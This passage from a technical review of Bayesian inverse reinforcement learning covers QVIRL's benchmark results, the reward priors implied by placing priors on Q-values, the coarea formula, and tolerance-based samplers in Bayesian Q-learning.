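Larger environments have no reference posterior, so the tests there measure how well the apprentice imitates the demonstrators. On Highway, the apprentice drives among other cars and earns reward for speed and keeping to the right. The demonstrators on both control tasks were trained agents that chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities. They used α = 3 on Lunar Lander and α = 5 on Highway, and QVIRL used the same values.

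The comparison with the IQ-Learn ensemble showed that QVIRL has an advantage on both tasks when data is scarce, which is also when its loss is closest to the Bayesian one. The other methods caught up when given 15 trajectories on Lunar Lander and three on Highway.

Experiments on Pong and Space Invaders tested whether the method works from raw pixels, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had demonstrated. Each method learned from 20 demonstrations. The table gives the average game score and the average log probability of held-out expert actions.

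| Method | Pong score | Pong log probability | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |

QVIRL's scores are within the margin of error of IQ-Learn's. Its log probabilities are much better, but its training directly maximises this kind of averaged probability, whereas the other methods' figures come from a single set of Q-values or action scores. Both games offer six actions, so random guessing would give a log probability of −1.79, and every method, including QVIRL, did worse than that.

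A prior over rewards for images requires a measure of how similar two screens are, and Bajgar and colleagues built one by hand. It compares small patches of the screen, the motion between consecutive frames, the coarse layout and the individual pixels, weighted differently for each game. The prior stayed fixed during training. Bajgar and colleagues did not compare the recovered rewards with the games' actual scoring, so the results show that QVIRL can imitate from pixels but provide little evidence about its reward posterior in this setting.

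All of these tests gave QVIRL the demonstrator's true α. In a separate gridworld experiment, Bajgar and colleagues tested every pairing of four true values of α with the same four assumed values. With few demonstrations, QVIRL predicted the best action most accurately when it assumed the demonstrator was less rational than it really was. With more demonstrations, using the true value mattered more, though a slight underestimate still did less harm than an overestimate. A user who has to guess α should therefore guess low. Bajgar and colleagues propose inferring α along with the Q-values in future work.

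### Active learning and computing time

Many rules that active learners use to choose the next demonstration require estimates of uncertainty about Q-values or policies, which AVRIL does not provide. On the random gridworlds, each method could request up to 30 demonstrations of five steps, using a rule that maximises expected information about the reward. To use this rule with AVRIL, Bajgar and colleagues had to draw rewards from its posterior and solve the planning problem for each one. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. On Lunar Lander, starting from one full demonstration and requesting segments of ten steps, QVIRL clearly outperformed random requests, both with this rule and with one that targets the risk of a poor policy.

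These experiments ended before the learner had seen any part of the board many times. Over a longer run, the loss could become a problem, because an active learner may keep querying a state if its uncertainty about that state hardly shrinks.

Outside Atari, each QVIRL training run took between 2 and 15 minutes on one CPU core. On a GPU, Pong took about 90 minutes and Space Invaders about seven hours. ValueWalk took hours on its control tasks and has no results on images. At its measured gridworld speeds, though, ValueWalk should take about 12 minutes to draw a thousand effective samples for an 8×8 board, which is within the range of a QVIRL run.

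## Priors placed directly on Q-functions

ValueWalk and QVIRL both start from a prior over rewards and carry it over to Q-functions. A user could instead place the prior directly on the Q-values and accept the reward prior it implies. The sampler then needs no determinant, because the prior is already a density over Q, and it uses the inverse Bellman operator only to convert each draw into a reward. The posterior is correct if the user holds those beliefs about Q, unlike when a sampler is given a reward prior and omits the determinant. However, the implied beliefs about rewards can be surprising.

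### The reward prior that follows

Suppose each state has two actions, all Q-values are independent standard normal variables, and γ = 0.9. If an action always leads to a different state, its reward is its own Q-value minus 0.9 times the larger of the next state's two Q-values. That larger value has mean 1/√π = 0.564 and variance 1 − 1/π = 0.682. The reward therefore has mean −0.9 × 0.564 = −0.51 and variance 1 + 0.81 × 0.682 = 1.55. The other rows below come from the same calculation, not from a published experiment.

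| What the action does | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to a different state | −0.51 | 1.25 |
| Leads to one of four other states, equally likely | −0.51 | 1.07 |
| Stays in the same state | −0.51 | 0.81 |
| Ends the episode | 0 | 1 |

In this example, every Q-value has the same prior distribution, but the implied rewards differ by type of action. With two actions per state, the average reward is about -0.5 for a step that continues the episode and zero for one that ends it. With four actions, the average reward for continuing falls to -0.93, because the largest of four Q-values tends to be higher than the largest of two. Raising the mean of all the Q-values to 5.08 would bring the average reward for continuing to zero in the two-action case, but it would also raise the average reward for ending the episode to 5.08.

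The rewards of two actions that lead from elsewhere to the same next state are also correlated, with a coefficient of 0.36, because the operator subtracts that state's value from both. The transition probabilities determine which values the operator subtracts, so the same prior on Q implies different beliefs about the agent's goals in a windy environment than in a calm one.

The effect on policies is larger. With independent, identically distributed Q-values, every combination of greedy actions is equally likely. In the two-state world, the agent stays in both states with probability 25%, compared with 2.4% when the rewards have independent standard normal priors. On a 12×12 board with four directions, a greedy policy drawn from the Q-prior contains on average 16.5 pairs of neighbouring squares between which the agent would shuttle forever. (There are 264 neighbouring pairs, and each forms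 such a loop with probability 1/16.)

### What demonstrations can and cannot correct

The Boltzmann likelihood is a product of one factor per recorded action, and each factor depends only on the Q-values of one state. If the prior treats the Q-values of different states as independent, they are also independent in the posterior, so actions recorded in one state provide no information about the Q-values of another. The method is then Bayesian behavioural cloning followed by a conversion to rewards, and the transition probabilities are used only in that conversion.

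Suppose unlimited demonstrations in the two-state world with reliable moves have shown that moving beats staying by 1 in state A and staying beats moving by 4 in state B. The table gives the posterior mean and standard deviation of each reward under the two priors, using the hard maximum.

| Prior | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal rewards | 0.15 ± 0.50 | −0.72 ± 0.87 | 1.35 ± 0.50 | −0.78 ± 0.87 |
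| Standard normal Q-values | −0.95 ± 0.07 | −1.30 ± 0.95 | 0.20 ± 0.07 | −2.45 ± 0.95 |

The Q-prior alone would make the user almost certain about the rewards for staying. An agent that stays forever collects ten times the reward for staying, so a belief that returns are about one unit in size determines that reward to within about a tenth of a unit. Widening the prior on Q to a standard deviation of 10 gives ±0.7 for staying but ±9.5 for moving, so no single width makes the two rewards similar in size.

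### When a prior on Q makes sense

Beliefs about returns are sometimes easier to state than beliefs about rewards. Someone who has watched a game many times may know the range of final scores without knowing how many points each move is worth. A prior on Q can express this knowledge directly. It should make the values of neighbouring states strongly correlated, since an agent one move away from a state can usually expect a similar return from there. Adding the same random offset to every Q-value is a simple way to do this. When γ is close to 1, the offset hardly affects the rewards, except for actions that end the episode.

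A prior on Q is also harmless when the user only wants to predict actions in the same environment. It misleads when the user treats the reward samples as evidence about goals or plans to use them in an environment with different transitions. It takes little computation to check the prior by drawing a few thousand Q-functions from it, applying the inverse Bellman operator, and seeing whether the resulting rewards look plausible.

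### Learning Q* when rewards are observed

Priors on Q are common in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent sees its rewards. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) and *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026), both by Guo, Ho and Singh, use the inverse Bellman relation as the likelihood. They study problems with a terminal goal state and no discounting, so γ = 1. For a candidate Q-function, the relation predicts the average reward of each state-action pair the agent has tried:

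g(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) max_b Q(s′,b)

The observed reward equals the reward predicted from Q plus noise with a known type of distribution. The likelihood of Q is therefore the product, over all observations, of the noise density at the difference between the observed and predicted rewards. This likelihood is multiplied by the prior, which in the experiments is an independent normal distribution for each Q-value.

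Many earlier Bayesian methods instead treat the observed reward plus an old estimate of the next state's value as a noisy measurement of Q(s,a). Guo, Ho and Singh object that the likelihood then changes whenever the estimate does, so it is unclear what the posterior describes. They also object that the calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the old estimate. Their own likelihood uses the same unknown Q-function on both sides of the Bellman equation.

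Their smallest example has one state besides the goal. The agent can wait and stay there, or leave and reach the goal, and each action has a reward of −1. The true Q-values are −2 for waiting and −1 for leaving. Suppose the agent has waited once and never left. The equation Q(wait) − max(Q(wait), Q(leave)) = −1 holds only if leaving is worth exactly 1 more than waiting, so the observation determines which action is better but not the value of either. Under their prior, which has mean zero and standard deviation 10, Q(wait) would still have a standard deviation of about 7. Demonstrations in IRL produce the same kind of ambiguity, but here the agent can resolve it by leaving once and observing the reward, which determines both values.

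### Thin sets and the coarea formula

When rewards have no noise, every observation gives an equation that Q must satisfy exactly. In the example, the first observation reduces a plane of possible Q-functions to a line, and the second reduces the line to a point. Guo, Ho and Singh prove that each new state-action pair removes one dimension when Q is a table and every policy that never reaches the goal has a value of minus infinity from some state. The posterior then has no ordinary density, because a line in a plane has zero area.

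The coarea formula supplies a density on the thin set itself. Let G map d numbers to n numbers, with n no larger than d, let DG be its matrix of partial derivatives, and let J = √det(DG DGᵀ). Then for any integrable function h,

∫ h(x) J(x) dx = ∫ [ ∫ over {x : G(x) = y} of h(x) dS ] dy

where dS measures length, area or volume along the set. Taking h to be the prior density divided by J shows that, given G(x) = y, the density along the set is proportional to the prior divided by J. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* derives the posterior over Q in this way. When the agent has observed every state-action pair, DG is the square matrix I − P̄ from ValueWalk with γ = 1, and J is its determinant.

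Dividing by J can change the conclusions substantially. Suppose an agent in state A can stay or move, its two Q-values have independent standard normal priors, γ = 0.9, and the observed reward for staying is 0. Two rays of Q-values fit this observation. If staying is better, then 0.1 × Q(stay) = 0, so Q(stay) = 0 and Q(move) can be any negative number. If moving is better, then Q(stay) = 0.9 × Q(move), with both positive. Both rays start at the origin, so the prior density has the same integral along each, and without the division the probability that staying is better would be 50%. J is 0.1 on the first ray and √1.81 ≈ 1.35 on the second, so dividing by it raises the probability to 93%.

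### Tolerances and samplers

Moving an MCMC chain along a thin set is difficult, so Guo, Ho and Singh treat each observed reward as if it had normal noise with standard deviation ε, called the tolerance. This thickens the set and gives the posterior an ordinary density that HMC can sample. As ε shrinks, this density approaches the exact posterior.

A tolerance ε that is too large causes two kinds of error. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* shows the first in an example with a single decision between two paths, each with two rewards. One path has the higher first reward but the lower total. The prior pulls all the Q-values towards zero, and this reduces the influence of the second reward more than that of the first, because the second affects the decision only through the next state's value. Suppose the first rewards differ by 1, the totals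 differ by 0.1 in the opposite direction, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1. The paper's formula then gives a 54% probability that the path with the lower total is better when ε = 0.5, 33% when ε = 0.1 and practically zero when ε = 0.01, even though the agent has observed all four rewards.

The second error comes from policies that never reach the goal. In the example with waiting and leaving, any Q-function that favours waiting predicts a reward of exactly 0 for waiting. The exact posterior gives such Q-functions no probability because the observed reward is −1. A likelihood with a tolerance only penalises them, and the penalty doesn't depend on how large Q(wait) is, so the posterior has a long tail towards high values of waiting. With both rewards observed and a prior standard deviation of 10, the probability that waiting is the better action is 79% for ε = 2, 60% for ε = 0.5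 and 0.7% for ε = 0.25. Widening the prior standard deviation to 100 raises the last figure to 6%. Guo, Ho and Singh prove that the total likelihood of Q-functions whose policies never reach the goal is infinite for any data, so only the prior keeps their posterior weight finite.

A discount factor γ below 1 gives every loop a finite value, but it changes the problem, and extreme values can still be fairly likely if γ is close to 1.

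Small tolerances make sampling difficult. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior over a Q-table consists of pieces of normal distributions, one for each combination of greedy actions in the next states. Its policy probabilities can be calculated exactly on small problems, but 20 next states with two actions each give more than a million pieces. The 2026 paper compares this exact calculation with HMC on Deep Sea, a standard test of exploration in which an agent descends through a triangular grid, choosing left or right at each step. At depth 5, each left step earns 0.03 and each right step earns −0.03, but an agent that always goes right earns an extra 1 at the end.

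The tolerance ε that made the posterior accurate also made it hard to sample. At ε = 0.01, the exact posterior quickly concentrated on the best policy, but HMC could not reliably find that policy with 2,000 steps per episode, half of them for tuning. HMC also converged slowly at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.5 or more, the agent did badly even with the exact calculation, because the noise was far larger than most of the rewards.

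The 2025 paper addresses this with sequential Monte Carlo, lowering the tolerance in stages. At each stage it reweights the population of Q-functions, replaces unlikely members with copies of likely ones when the weights become too uneven, and moves every member with HMC. The size of each reduction depends on how much it would lower the effective sample size. The method still requires a lot of computation, because each HMC step uses all the data collected so far.

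### Bellman maps between different numbers of dimensions

The agent in *Bayesian Exploration Networks* learns from targets b = r + γ max_a Q(s′,a), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. If the state has n coordinates, the map from (r, s′) to b turns n + 1 numbers into one. By the coarea formula, the density of b is the density of (r, s′) divided by the length of the gradient of b with respect to (r, s′), integrated over the surface of pairs that give the same b.

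For example, suppose the next state is a single number with value V(s′) = 2s′, and r and s′ are independent standard normal variables. With γ = 0.9, b = r + 1.8s′ and J = √(1 + 1.8²) = 2.06. The joint density of r and s′ integrates to 0.399 along the line where b = 0. Dividing by J gives 0.194, which matches the density of b at zero, since b is normal with variance 4.24. J is always at least 1 here because b changes one for one with r. J has no such lower bound for the inverse Bellman operator, and it was 0.1 on one of the rays above.

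Fellows and colleagues use the formula to show which distribution of targets matches a given model of rewards and transitions. Their algorithm does not calculate the formula, because finding the surface for a neural-network Q-function is impractical. Instead, they model b directly with a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns a simple random variable into one with a more complicated distribution. They also use the formula to show that the usual assumption of normally distributed targets can be badly wrong, since a curved value function distorts the distribution even when rewards and transitions are normal.

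### Uncertainty about the Bellman operator

Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, put the uncertainty somewhere else. They hold one Q-function fixed and ask what the Bellman operator would return if applied to it. The agent doesn't know, because it doesn't know the rewards and transitions. (Their operator follows a given policy, so it has no maximum.)

Suppose moving from A has a reward of −0.44 and reaches B 80% of the time, otherwise staying at A, and the estimated state values are 10 for A and 12 for B. With γ = 0.9, a successful move gives a target of 10.36 and a failed one gives 8.56. The targets average 10, which is the operator's output for this state and action. Each recorded target is therefore a noisy measurement of that output, not of the true Q-value, which could be quite different if the estimates of 10 and 12 are wrong.

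The user places a prior on the parameters of a model that predicts these outputs, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior over operators. Averaging over this posterior gives a single operator, and training looks for the Q-function that the operator leaves unchanged. Since the targets depend on the Q-function, the posterior must be updated whenever the Q-function changes. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson point out that earlier methods ignored this dependence and so left terms out of their gradients. They prove that as the data grows, the posterior concentrates on the operator in the model's family that best fits the true one.

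### Which lessons apply to demonstrations

The main difference between reinforcement learning and IRL is how long the prior matters. On Deep Sea, a prior standard deviation of 10 implies rewards with a mean of −5.6 and a standard deviation of 13 for steps that don't reach the goal, while the true rewards are almost all ±0.03. In reinforcement learning, this does little harm at a small tolerance because the agent soon observes the rewards. In IRL, the rewards aren't observed, and no number of demonstrations would correct the level of the Q-values. The usual advice in reinforcement learning to choose a wide prior to encourage exploration is therefore unsafe in IRL if the user wants to interpret the rewards.

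Thin sets occur in IRL when the user fixes some rewards exactly, as with an anchor action whose reward is zero. Giving the anchor a small prior variance instead amounts to adding a tolerance, and HMC's difficulty at ε = 0.01 suggests that a very small variance would slow ValueWalk down. Solving the anchor's linear equation for the state values avoids this problem. For a few known rewards that are not anchors, such as the price of a drug, the sampler could use the observed-reward likelihood alongside the Boltzmann likelihood, which would also help determine the level of the Q-values.

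Part of the exact calculation still applies. With a Gaussian reward prior, the density over Q is also piecewise Gaussian, with one piece per greedy policy, each multiplied by its own constant determinant. Before any demonstrations are included, a developer could calculate the exact policy probabilities on a small board and check a sampler against them. Demonstrations add a Boltzmann likelihood, which is not Gaussian, so the pieces are no longer Gaussian either.

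An observer without rewards cannot apply the method in *Bayesian Bellman Operators* directly, because calculating its targets requires rewards. The idea could still help when the transition probabilities are unknown. The inverse operator needs only the expected value of the next state, so a user could place a prior on that one number for each state-action pair instead of on a distribution over next states. But the number depends on the Q-function, so a sampler that proposes thousands of Q-functions would need a new posterior for each one. Fellows and colleagues avoid most of that work because they train only one Q-function at a time.
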